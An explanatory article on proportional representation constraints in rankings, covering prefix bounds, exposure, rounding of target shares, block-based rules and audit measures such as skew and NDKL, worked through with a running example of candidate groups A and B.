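# Proportional representation constraints in ranking: what they require and how they are checked

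## What a limit on every prefix of a ranking requires

A ranking puts candidates in order. The candidates may be job or university applicants, web pages, news articles or photographs. They often belong to groups that someone has reason to care about, such as women and men, age bands, or the newspapers that the articles come from. Proportional representation constraints set a minimum or maximum number of members of each group in a ranking.

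A prefix constraint is a rule about how groups are represented in the first k places of a ranking, called the prefix of length k or the top k. For example, a rule might require women to hold at least one of the first five places and at least three of the first ten. The full version sets a limit for every k, from the first place alone to the whole list. The idea took this general form in 2017. It applies limits to prefixes because people who use a ranking often stop reading early, so a place near the top is worth more than one near the bottom.

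### Position bias

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) defines the position bias of a rank as the fraction of users who examine the item at that rank. Researchers can measure it directly with eye tracking or estimate it by swapping results between ranks, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) explains.

Good results tend to be near the top, so heavy clicking there is weak evidence that position itself affects what people choose. Experiments that change the order of the results give better evidence. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied the position of the result people were looking for on the first page of a web search. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* describes another 2007 experiment, in which Pan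 and colleagues gave search tasks to three groups of college students. One group saw Google's results in their original order, one saw the first two swapped, and one saw the whole page reversed. The students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement of the results.

Even with AI-written answers above the links, *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) found that the top left of the page still drew the most attention. Some of the evidence from outside web search is weaker. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. Nobody had randomised the order, so part of that gap may come from better recommendations being ranked higher.

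A group's share of a list can change considerably further down, so a recruiter who stops early may get a different picture of who is available from one who reads on. In *FA*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) collected search results from XING, a job site that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for economists, women held 10% of the first ten places and 27% of the first forty. In a search for market research analysts, their share fell from 80% to 57%.

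### Why a quota on the whole list is too weak

Suppose 20 candidates, 12 from group A and 8 from group B, compete for ten places. Candidates are numbered within each group from the highest score to the lowest. Ranking everyone by score alone gives the ten places to A1, A2, A3, B1, A4, A5, B2, A6, A7 and B3, in that order. B4 ranks eleventh and misses out.

Group B makes up 40% of the pool and holds three of the ten places. Suppose an employer sets a quota of at least four members of B among the ten. The least disruptive way to meet it is to drop A7, move B3 up to ninth place and put B4 in tenth. But any list with four members of B meets the quota, including one that puts six members of A first and B in places 7 to 10.

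| Place, or prefix length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | A4 | A5 | B2 | A6 | A7 | B3 |
| Members of B in its top k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| List with B at the bottom | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| Members of B in its top k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

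The second list meets the quota that the score order fails, but readers who stop anywhere from fourth to seventh place see fewer members of B in it than in the score order. B1, who came fourth on score, has dropped to seventh. Only readers who reach ninth place see more members of B in the second list.

Each further place can add at most one member of B. If the first ten places must include at least four members of B, the first nine must therefore include at least three, the first eight at least two and the first seven at least one. The first six need not include any. The second list includes exactly this minimum at every prefix.

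*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives a similar example from university admissions, where an officer interviews the top four of eight applicants in ranked order. Half of the applicants are women, but the four best scores belong to three men and one woman. Replacing the lowest-scoring of those men with the next-highest-scoring woman gives two of each, but the first two interviews still go to men. To balance the shorter prefixes as well, the officer must move a woman into one of the first two places.

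### The definition

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, put a limit on every group at every prefix. A ranking satisfies their constraints if, for every group ℓ and every k from 1 to n,

L(k, ℓ) ≤ number of members of group ℓ in the top k ≤ U(k, ℓ).

Here n is the number of places in the ranking, and m is the number of candidates in the pool, which is usually much larger. The letter ℓ stands for any one of the g groups. The lower bound L(k, ℓ) is the fewest members of group ℓ that the top k places may hold, and the upper bound U(k, ℓ) is the most. Both are whole numbers. To do algebra with the count of group members, Celis and colleagues record a ranking as a table of zeros and ones, in which x(i, j) is 1 if candidate i is in place j and 0 otherwise. Every place holds exactly one candidate, and no candidate holds two places. The number of members of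 group ℓ in the top k is then the sum of x(i, j) over all candidates i in the group and all places j from 1 to k.

In the example m is 20, n is 10 and g is 2, so a full set of constraints has 40 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each group at each of ten prefixes. Half of them are redundant because everyone in the pool belongs to either A or B. For example, "at least two members of B in the top seven" and "at most five members of A in the top seven" are the same rule. This doesn't work with three groups, because a lower bound for one group no longer determines an upper bound for any single other group. Groups may also overlap. The motivating case in the paper is a search for images of computer scientists, where each image counts towards several groups at once, by gender, ethnicity and age.

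A lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of k have no effect, since the first k positions always contain between 0 and k members of any group. The quota on the whole top ten is therefore a special case of the definition. It sets a lower bound of 4 for group B at k = 10, every other lower bound to 0, and every upper bound to k.

Now suppose the employer adds two more lower bounds for B, so that the top four must include at least one member, the top seven at least two and the top ten at least four. The score order meets the first two bounds and misses the last by one. The list with B at the bottom meets the last and fails the other two. The gentle repair, with B in places 4, 7, 9 and 10, meets all three. A ranking fails if it misses the bound at any prefix, even if it exceeds the bounds at others.

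Limits can also be set at only some prefix lengths. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) calls a ranking k-fair if it respects the bounds at one chosen prefix length, k. It calls a ranking block-k-fair if the ranking respects the bounds at every prefix of at least k places whose length is a multiple of some block size, such as ten.

It matters that the limits are cumulative, always counting from first place. If each short stretch of the list has its own limit instead, the ranking as a whole can be unrepresentative when the stretches are very short. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six items, half of them in a protected group, and a required share of 50%. In a stretch of one place, half a member rounds down to a minimum of 0 and up to a maximum of 1,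 so either group may take the place. Separate limits for every place therefore exclude no ranking, and all three protected items can end up at the bottom. Likewise, in the ten-place example, ten members of A in a row would satisfy ten separate limits.

### The bounds are inputs

The definition fixes the form of a fairness rule, but whoever uses the framework chooses the limits L and U. Celis and colleagues reason that fairness can mean different things in different settings, so they "take the constraints as input".

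This freedom allows rules that few people would call fair. An employer could set the upper bound for group B to 0 at every prefix, and a list with no members of B would then satisfy the constraints. An employer could also take the bounds from the score order, requiring no members of B in the top three, one in the top four and so on, and the score order would automatically pass. A reader therefore learns very little from the statement that a ranking "satisfies its prefix constraints" without knowing the bounds and who chose them. The bounds usually start from a target share, such as B's 40% share of the pool, and someone must then round the number this gives at each prefix to whole candidates.

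The authors were also thinking mainly of documents and web pages. They accept that under their constraints two items of equal value can have different chances of a high place if they belong to different groups. They add that this may need further thought if the items are people.

### Two papers in 2017

The framework appeared in April 2017, and FA*IR, an algorithm for ranking job candidates and other people, appeared that June. Celis and colleagues, who presented the framework in 2018 at ICALP, a conference on theoretical computer science, mainly studied how hard it is to compute the best ranking under given bounds. For FA*IR, Zehlike and colleagues worked with one protected group and a minimum share, and used a statistical test to decide how far below that share a prefix may fall. They presented the test as the answer to how the bounds should be constructed, a question Celis and colleagues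 had left open.

In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues credit earlier work by Yang and Stoyanovich with the first formal fairness measure that takes account of rank. The measure compares a group's share of the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on with its share of the whole list, gives the shorter prefixes more weight, and adds up the differences. The total measures how far a ranking departs from proportion, but it sets no limit that a ranking could break.

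### How exposure differs

The main alternative to counting members in prefixes is to add up the attention each group receives. Singh and Joachims give each place j a weight v(j), its position bias, and call the weight of a candidate's place the candidate's exposure. Their simplest rule requires the two groups to have equal average exposure. A common choice of weight is 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1 for first place, 0.43 for fourth and 0.29 for tenth.

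Their example has six applicants for a programming job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The paper puts the women's loss of exposure at 30%, but its own weights give average exposures of 0.71 and 0.39, a loss of about 45%. Either way, a gap of 0.03 in average relevance produces a large gap in exposure. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes this the central objection to counting, because a count at set positions does not fully capture how much visibility can be lost through a small difference in score. In the example with groups A and B, a rule that requires one member of B in the top four is met whether B1 is first or fourth, although first place carries more than twice the weight.

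Under an exposure constraint, one high place can make up for several low ones. Consider the list B1, A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6, B2, B3, B4. With the weights above, group B receives 42% of the attention in the ten places, slightly more than its 40% share of the pool. But members of A hold places two through seven, so the top seven contain only one member of B. The list therefore violates a lower bound of two members of B at k = 7.

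Lower bounds at every prefix guarantee a group a minimum exposure, but the converse fails, as the list with B1 at the top shows. Suppose a reader starts at the top and stops after place k with probability q(k). The reader reaches place j with probability v(j) = q(j) + q(j+1) + … + q(n), which is the weight of that place. Group B's total exposure is the sum of v(j) over the places it holds, which equals the sum over all k of q(k) times the number of members of B in the top k. So if the top k always holds at least L(k) members of B, the group's total exposure is at least the sum of q(k) × L(k), whatever the reader's stopping probabilities are. The prefix bounds therefore guarantee a minimum of attention without anyone having to estimate the weights. This is useful in practice because, according to the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, there is no agreement on how to define exposure or how much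 importance to give position.

Exposure rules can also average over several rankings. Singh and Joachims compute a probability distribution over rankings and draw one ranking for each user, so their constraints hold in expectation but any single list may violate them. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) considers individuals instead of groups and requires that the attention each person accumulates over a series of rankings be proportional to the relevance that person accumulates. A single ranking generally cannot achieve this, because two equally relevant people cannot share a position, but a person placed too low in one ranking can be placed higher in a later one. Prefix bounds apply to each list separately, so they don't allow such compensation. This may be stricter than necessary for drivers or hosts who appear in thousands of rankings a year. But a person who applies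 for one job appears in only one list, so later rankings cannot make up for a low position.

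## Setting target shares and turning them into whole-number bounds

Let p be a group's target share of the places, so that it is due pk of the first k places. Someone has to choose p and decide what to do when pk is not a whole number and which values of k the bounds apply to.

### Choosing the target share

Most papers use one of two formulas. Equal representation gives every group the same number of places, k/g, where g is the number of groups. Proportional representation gives each group k times its share of the pool, so a group with 8 members among 20 candidates is due 0.4k places. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, write both as upper bounds.

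In the example with 12 members of group A and 8 of group B, proportional representation gives B four of the ten places and equal representation gives it five. The argument for four is that half of each group then gets a place. With five places each, 63% of B and 42% of A get in.

That argument depends on who is counted in the pool. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a ranking system that LinkedIn built for recruiters. Setting the target to a group's share of all candidates corresponds to demographic parity, which means equal selection rates for whole groups. Setting it to the group's share of qualified candidates corresponds to equal opportunity, which means equal selection rates among the qualified. Demographic parity ignores qualifications, so it would require the same gender mix at the top of the results for every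 job.

LinkedIn based its target shares on the qualified candidates, and counted everyone who matched the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. Geyik and colleagues justify this choice as simple to explain and consistent for recruiters. For example, a recruiter who learns the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, then sees the same mix at the top of the search results.

A target based on the pool reflects any bias in how the pool was formed. Suppose a biased first sift removes four of the eight members of B, leaving B1 to B4. The pool shrinks to 16 and B's share falls to 25%, so B is due 2.5 of the ten places instead of four. The score order, which gives B three places, fell short of proportional representation before the sift but now satisfies it at every prefix. A search criterion that excludes many capable women would lower the target for women in the same way. Sifting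 by score doesn't guarantee an unbiased pool, since, as Mehrotra and Vishnoi note, human and societal biases can affect the scores too.

Equal representation avoids this problem because it ignores the pool. It also suits rankings that shape how readers see a group, such as image results for an occupation, where that impression may matter more than each image's chance of appearing. But each group's share depends on how the groups are defined. If the employer splits A into two age bands, there are three groups instead of two, and B's share falls from a half to a third.

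A law or policy can supply the figure instead. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) cites a Spanish rule that women make up 40% of election candidates in large voting districts, and an Indian rule that reserves 10% of government recruitment for people from economically weaker sections of society. A legal figure removes the need to argue about the pool, but it may apply only to a total. The Indian rule covers recruitment as a whole, so turning it into prefix bounds adds a requirement about the first 20 or the first 50 people on a list.

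The four-fifths rule is harder to convert. This US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring is met when each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) expresses the rule in counts, by setting every group's minimum to at least 80% of every group's maximum. The two versions can give different results when groups differ in size. If A has 12 candidates and B has 8, selecting six from A and four from B gives both groups a selection rate of 50%, which satisfies the guideline. But four is only 67% of six, so the count version rejects this selection. With two groups and ten places, it accepts only five from each group.

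Organisations can also voluntarily commit to a distribution, which may cover combinations of attributes. For example, three gender categories and three age bands make nine groups, and each needs its own share.

The target can also be a range. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formulation, the designer chooses a lower share λ and an upper share μ for each group. A single target p is the special case where λ = μ = p.

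### Rounding

Half of three places is one and a half, and no ranking can give a group exactly that. The usual solution is to round the minimum down and the maximum up:

L = ⌊λk⌋ and U = ⌈μk⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Rounding in the wrong direction can make the bounds impossible to meet. In first place, A is due 0.6 of a place and B is due 0.4. Rounding both minimums up would require a member of each group in the same place, and rounding both maximums down would bar both groups from it. Rounding to the nearest whole number works in this example, but it fails with three equal groups, because each group's share of first place is a third, which rounds to zero and leaves no group to fill it.

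With a target of 40% for B and 60% for A, the bounds for the ten places are as follows.

| Prefix length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places due to B (0.4k) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Minimum for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum for B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum for A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
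| Maximum for A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

At k = 5 and k = 10 the target is a whole number, so the minimum and maximum are equal, and B must have exactly two members in the top 5 and exactly four in the top 10. At every other prefix, two counts are allowed.

The minimum for B and the maximum for A add up to k in every column. This is true of any two groups whose shares add up to one, because k − ⌊pk⌋ = ⌈(1−p)k⌉. So a lower bound on one group is still an upper bound on the other after rounding. Geyik and colleagues regard the minimum as the more important bound for fairness.

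With three groups, setting only maximums can leave a group below its minimum. Suppose the target shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and a list of four starts with one member of each small group, followed by two members of the large group. No group exceeds its rounded-up maximum at any prefix, so a check that uses only maximums would accept the list. But the large group has nobody in the top two, where its minimum is one.

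Rounding down also delays a small group's first guaranteed place, because a group with target share p has none until k reaches 1/p. For B, the first guaranteed place comes at k = 3, and for a group with a 10% target it comes at k = 10. Rounding always lowers the guarantee by less than one person, which matters much more in the top five than in the top 500.

### Which prefixes to bind

k-fairness, which applies the bounds at a single prefix length, is enough when everyone in that prefix gets the same thing, for example when an employer interviews the first ten candidates and ignores their order.

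In *Rank Aggregation with Proportionate Fairness*, Wei, Islam and colleagues (2022) argue for setting bounds at every prefix. In their example, a university ranks 12 applicants for a few faculty posts and makes offers down the list until it has filled them. Nobody knows who will decline, so the offers could stop at any position. Bounds at every prefix keep each group's share of the offers close to its target wherever they stop. They don't guarantee the same for acceptances, because one group may decline more often.

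Six of the 12 applicants are women. Combining the four committee members' rankings without regard to gender gives a list of three women, then six men, then three women. Women hold half of the top six and half of the whole list, so the list is k-fair at k = 6 and k = 12. But the top three includes no men, and the top nine includes only three women, one below the minimum of four.

Other rules apply to only some prefixes, or to something other than prefixes. In the table, h is the length of a prefix and b is the length of a block of places.

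| Rule | Where it counts members | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| k-fair | The top k, for one chosen k | ⌊λk⌋ to ⌈μk⌉ |
| Strict-k-fair | The top h, for every h from k upwards | ⌊λh⌋ to ⌈μh⌉ |
| Block-k-fair | The top h, for every h from k upwards that is a multiple of b | λh to μh |
| Separate blocks | Places 1 to b, places b+1 to 2b, and so on | λb to μb, rounded if necessary |
| Consecutive places | Any b places in a row | λb to μb |

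Chakraborty and colleagues define the first three. Strict-k-fairness with k = 1 applies to every prefix. Block-k-fairness needs no rounding, because its definition requires a block length b that makes λb and μb whole numbers for every group. For shares of 40% and 60%, any multiple of five works. Some shares allow fewer block lengths. The 12 applicants for the faculty posts include three junior, four mid-career and five senior people, so the shortest block that gives all three groups a whole number is 12, the entire list. The paper's 2022 conference version claimed results for a stronger notion than block-fairness, but some of the technical claims were wrong.

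Separate blocks can match pages of search results or the part of a feed that fits on a screen, as in the 2023 paper by Gorantla and colleagues. The rule about consecutive places comes from *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020).

The table below compares the rules for ten places, blocks of five and a target of exactly 40% for B. Each row is a ranking, described by the places B holds.

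| Places held by B | Top 10 only | Every prefix | Top 5 and top 10 | Separate blocks of 5 | Any 5 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8, 10 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 4, 5, 9, 10 | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| 3, 4, 6, 10 | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |

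A bound on the top ten alone is the weakest rule. A ranking that passes at every prefix also passes at the top five and top ten. A ranking that passes for every five consecutive places also passes for separate blocks of five, since each block is five consecutive places. Passing for separate blocks guarantees passing at the top five and top ten, because the top five is the first block and the counts in the first two blocks add up to the count in the top ten.

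A ranking can satisfy the bounds on every five consecutive places but violate those on a prefix, and vice versa. If the members of B are in places 4, 5, 9 and 10, every five consecutive places include exactly two of them, but the top three places include none when they should include one. If the members of B are in places 3, 4, 6 and 10, every prefix is within its bounds, but places 5 to 9 include only one of them instead of two.

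Checking separate blocks of five gives the same results here as checking the two prefixes only because the lower and upper shares are equal. Suppose instead that B may hold between 40% and 80% of the places, and that all four members of B are in the first four. Every prefix passes, because B never exceeds its maximum early on and still holds 40% of the top ten. Yet places 6 to 10 include no members of B, and a separate limit on that block would require two. Cumulative bounds allow a surplus near the top to make up for a gap lower down.

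When λb is not whole, the rounding errors from separate blocks add up, as in the earlier example with stretches of one place. With blocks of three places and a target of a half, B can end up with only 10 of the first 30 places, five fewer than its target. If the rule rounds at each prefix instead, the shortfall always stays below one place.

Gorantla and colleagues chose consecutive places because their rule still holds after candidates are removed from the top of the list. Suppose B holds places 3, 4, 6 and 10, and the first four candidates take other jobs. The next five candidates then include one member of B instead of two, although the original list passed at every prefix. If the list had passed for every five places in a row, it would still pass after losing its top four. But a rule with a single exact target leaves very little freedom. Moving the five-place window down by one drops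 one candidate and adds another, who must belong to the same group to keep the count the same. The sequence of groups therefore repeats every five places. A gap between λ and μ allows more orderings.

### Using blocks to approximate prefixes

Limits on separate blocks make some ranking problems easier to compute, and they can closely reproduce prefix bounds. Gorantla and colleagues (2023) show that, for any prefix bounds that at least one ranking satisfies, limits can be set on blocks of two places so that every ranking within those limits breaks the prefix bounds by at most one member at any position.

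The proof starts with a ranking that satisfies the prefix bounds. For each pair of places (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the number of members from each group becomes both the minimum and the maximum for that group. Any other ranking that meets these limits has the same group totals as the original after every complete pair. After the first place in a pair, the two rankings' totals for each group can differ by at most one.

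The original ranking has members of B in places 3, 5, 8 and 10, so its consecutive pairs of places contain 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 members of B. A ranking with B in places 4, 6, 8 and 10 has the same counts. It satisfies the prefix bounds at every even k, but it is one member of B short at k = 3 and at k = 5.

An error of one is proportionally largest near the top of the ranking, where the bound is smallest. At k = 3 the minimum is one, so a shortfall of one means B loses all of its guaranteed representation. At k = 5 it loses half, and at k = 101, where the minimum is 40, it loses 2.5%. The approximation is therefore good for long lists but poor for the first few places, which get the most attention.

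Longer blocks give a worse approximation. Suppose a page of ten results must include four members of B. One ranking that meets this requirement can put all four in the top five, while another can put none there.

The block limits also exclude some rankings that satisfy the prefix bounds, because they copy the counts of a single ranking. For example, a ranking with members of B in places 3, 4, 6 and 10 satisfies the bounds at every prefix, but the block limits allow only one member of B across places 3 and 4.

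### Proportionate fairness

The rule that each group's count must be its exact share, rounded down or up, predates the work on fair rankings. Baruah, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *Proportionate Progress*, developed it for scheduling, where tasks take turns using a limited resource such as a processor. Each task has a weight w, the fraction of the time it should receive. A schedule is proportionately fair, or P-fair, if after every t units of time each task has had either ⌊wt⌋ or ⌈wt⌉ turns.

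They also state the rule in terms of lag, which is wt minus the number of turns the task has had. In a P-fair schedule the lag stays strictly between −1 and 1, so no task is a full turn ahead or behind. One of their examples is an airline with more flight crews than aeroplanes. A crew that should work 40% of days will have worked two of the first five days and either two or three of the first six.

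Baruah and colleagues proved that such a schedule exists whenever the weights add up to no more than the available resources, and that no tighter limit on lag works in general. For example, if ten tasks with equal weights share one resource, the first task is 0.9 of a turn ahead after one unit of time, and the last task is 0.9 of a turn behind just before it starts.

Wei and colleagues applied the rule to combining several rankings into one. They trace it further back, to the chairman assignment problem, in which a union chooses a chairman every year from one of several states, and each state's total number of chairmen should stay proportional to its weight at all times. In a ranking, places correspond to years and groups to states. Wei and colleagues call a ranking p-fair if, for every k up to the length of the list, each group has either ⌊pk⌋ or ⌈pk⌉ members in the top k, where p is its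 share of the pool. They also define a relaxed version that loosens both bounds by a fixed number of candidates.

Chakraborty and colleagues, who worked on the problem independently at the same time, point out that this is a restrictive special case of their framework, in which λ and μ both equal the pool share.

The scheduling paper gives formulas for the earliest and latest time at which a task can have each of its turns. In a ranking, this means a group's jth member can come no earlier than place ⌊(j−1)/p⌋ + 1 and no later than place ⌈j/p⌉. With a share of 40%, B's first member must be in places 1 to 3, the second in places 3 to 5, the third in 6 to 8 and the fourth in 8 to 10.

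A high place in a ranking is worth more than a low one, whereas every working day in the airline example counts the same. A p-fair ranking can put B at the early end of every range, in places 1, 3, 6 and 8, or at the late end, in places 3, 5, 8 and 10. With the logarithmic attention weights from the comparison with exposure, B receives 48% of the attention in the first case and 33% in the second.

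## Checking a ranking against exact bounds, with or without slack

An auditor checks a ranking against a table of bounds by counting. The auditor must fix the pool, the target shares and every candidate's group label before anyone looks at the ranking, since changing any of them later could turn a fail into a pass. The auditor then reads down the list, keeping a running count for each group, and after each place compares every count with that group's minimum and maximum. The output lists the prefixes that fail, with the group concerned and the size of each breach.

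A ranking with n places and g groups has n × g counts to compare, so the time needed to check it is proportional to n × g. With 100 places and nine groups, a computer can compare all 900 counts in a fraction of a second.

The table below compares the score order in the running example with targets of 40% for B and 60% for A. The last row applies to the discussion of slack that follows.

| Prefix length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
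|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Members of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Maximum for A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Slack A would need | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

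B falls one member short at k = 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Each shortfall for B is an excess for A, so checking one group is enough.

### Allowing some slack

An auditor may tolerate small breaches by allowing a slack of ε, which raises each maximum from U to U(1+ε). At k = 3 the score order has three members of A against a maximum of two, so it passes only if ε is at least 0.5. At k = 10 it has seven against a maximum of six, so a slack of 1/6 is enough.

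Any single slack value applied to the whole list is too strict near the top or too loose further down. Counts are whole numbers, so slack has no effect until εU reaches 1. A slack of 1/6 therefore changes nothing in the first eight prefixes, where A's maximum is at most five, and the score order still fails at k = 3, 5, 6 and 8. A slack of 0.5 lets the score order pass everywhere, but it would also let A hold nine of the first ten places and 90 of the first 100, and B's guaranteed share of a long list would drop from 40% to 10%.

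A slack of 1 doubles every maximum, which removes the limit for a group whose target is half or more. One of the fast approximate algorithms that Celis and colleagues propose can exceed an upper bound by this same factor of two in artificial examples, though they expect smaller breaches on real data.

Alternatively, the slack can depend on the position, so that the maximum becomes U(k)(1+ε(k)). Mehrotra and Vishnoi do this for rankings with uncertain group labels. A simpler version allows one extra candidate at every prefix, a slack of 1/2 at k = 3 and 1/60 at k = 100. The score order passes under that rule, but an error of one candidate again disadvantages B most near the top, as it did with blocks of two places.

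### Measuring how badly a ranking fails

A pass-or-fail check gives the same result for a ranking that misses one bound as for one that misses fifty. Geyik and colleagues define several measures that distinguish between them.

InfeasibleIndex is the number of prefixes in which at least one group is below its rounded-down minimum. InfeasibleCount is the number of groups below their minimum in each prefix, summed over all prefixes. Both equal six for the score order. With two groups they always agree, because the two groups cannot both be below their minimums in the same prefix. With three groups they can differ. If the targets are 50%, 25% and 25% and the large group takes all of the first four places, the prefix of four adds one to InfeasibleIndex and two to InfeasibleCount.

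Neither number measures the size of a shortfall. The list with B in places 7 to 10 has the same InfeasibleIndex as the score order, six, even though B is two members short at k = 5 and k = 6 and the score order is never more than one short.

*Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-sided index, which also counts the prefixes where some group exceeds its maximum. With two groups, this index counts every breach twice, so the score order gets 12 in a list of ten places. The paper also defines a percentage of fair positions as 100% minus the ratio of the index to the length of the list. For the score order this gives −20%, although four of the ten prefixes pass.

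Skew compares a group's share of one prefix with its target:

Skew of group ℓ at k = ln(share of ℓ in the top k ÷ target share of ℓ).

A skew of zero means that the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means that it has less. In the top ten of the score order, B has a skew of ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 and A has ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group and MaxSkew is the highest, so here they are −0.29 and 0.15. The logarithm gives a group with half its target share −0.69 and a group with double its share +0.69. (Geyik and colleagues print −0.3 for a group at half its target, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

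*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a study of what people involved in recruitment want from fairness measures, suggests skew for the ranked lists that recruiters use. Skew is easy to explain, but it covers one prefix at a time and doesn't allow for rounding. For example, one member of B in the top three meets the bound but gives a skew of −0.18. A group with no members in the prefix has a skew of minus infinity, and this always happens to at least one group when the prefix contains only the first place. MinSkew also doesn't show which group is worst off or how the others are doing.

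*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) drops the logarithm and divides the lowest ratio by the highest. For the top ten by score, this gives 0.75/1.17, or 0.64. When the targets are the groups' shares of the pool, the result equals the ratio of the groups' selection rates, here 3/8 divided by 7/12. The US four-fifths guideline compares this same ratio with 0.8.

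Normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence (NDKL) combines all prefixes and all groups into one number. At each prefix, the auditor averages the groups' skews, weighting each by the group's share of that prefix. For the top five of the score order, this average is 0.2 × (−0.69) + 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.09. The auditor then averages these values over all prefixes, using the same logarithmic weights as for exposure, which give shorter prefixes more weight. The score order has an NDKL of 0.27, and the first three prefixes account for 88% of it.

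The table compares five lists of ten. The two infeasibility measures share a column because they are equal here.

| Places held by B | InfeasibleIndex and InfeasibleCount | MinSkew, top 5 | MaxSkew, top 5 | MinSkew, top 10 | MaxSkew, top 10 | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 (score order) | 6 | −0.69 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | −∞ | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
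| 1, 3, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3, 5, 8, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The list with B in places 2, 6, 8 and 10 violates the minimum at k = 5, but it has a lower NDKL than either list that satisfies every bound. No cut-off on NDKL can therefore replace the exact check. The main reason is that first place has the largest weight and can hold only one group. NDKL is zero only if every prefix matches the targets exactly, and a list of ten with these targets cannot get below 0.11.

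NDKL does not show which group has too few places, and its values are hard to compare between settings. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) gives its range as zero to ln(1/p), where p is the smallest target share. NDKL reaches the maximum when the smallest group takes every place. If that group gets no places, the value is much lower, at 0.51 for a 40% target and 0.11 for a 10% target. A list that completely excludes a small minority can therefore have a better (lower) NDKL than any list in the table.

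In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) found similar problems in a measure closely related to NDKL that divides by the highest value possible for the candidates. They generated rankings of 20 to 500 candidates with the whole protected group at the top or at the bottom. The values for these extremes changed with list length and, in a further test, with the group's share of the pool.

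The NDKL formula varies between implementations. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier results, reports that the original code had a normalisation term missing from the published definition. It also warns that swapping the actual and target shares changes the result. In the running example, the swap would make NDKL infinite because B has no members in the first prefix.

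### Mistakes that change the result

An audit can do all this arithmetic correctly and still mislead if it takes the target shares from the wrong pool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's active labour force but were almost completely absent from the agency's recruitment platform. If an auditor based the target shares on the platform's users, the minimum for this group would be zero at every prefix and every ranking would pass.

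Ties are easier to overlook. If A3 and B1 had the same score, the running example would pass or fail at k = 3 depending on which of them the software listed first. The auditor should check both orders and report both results.

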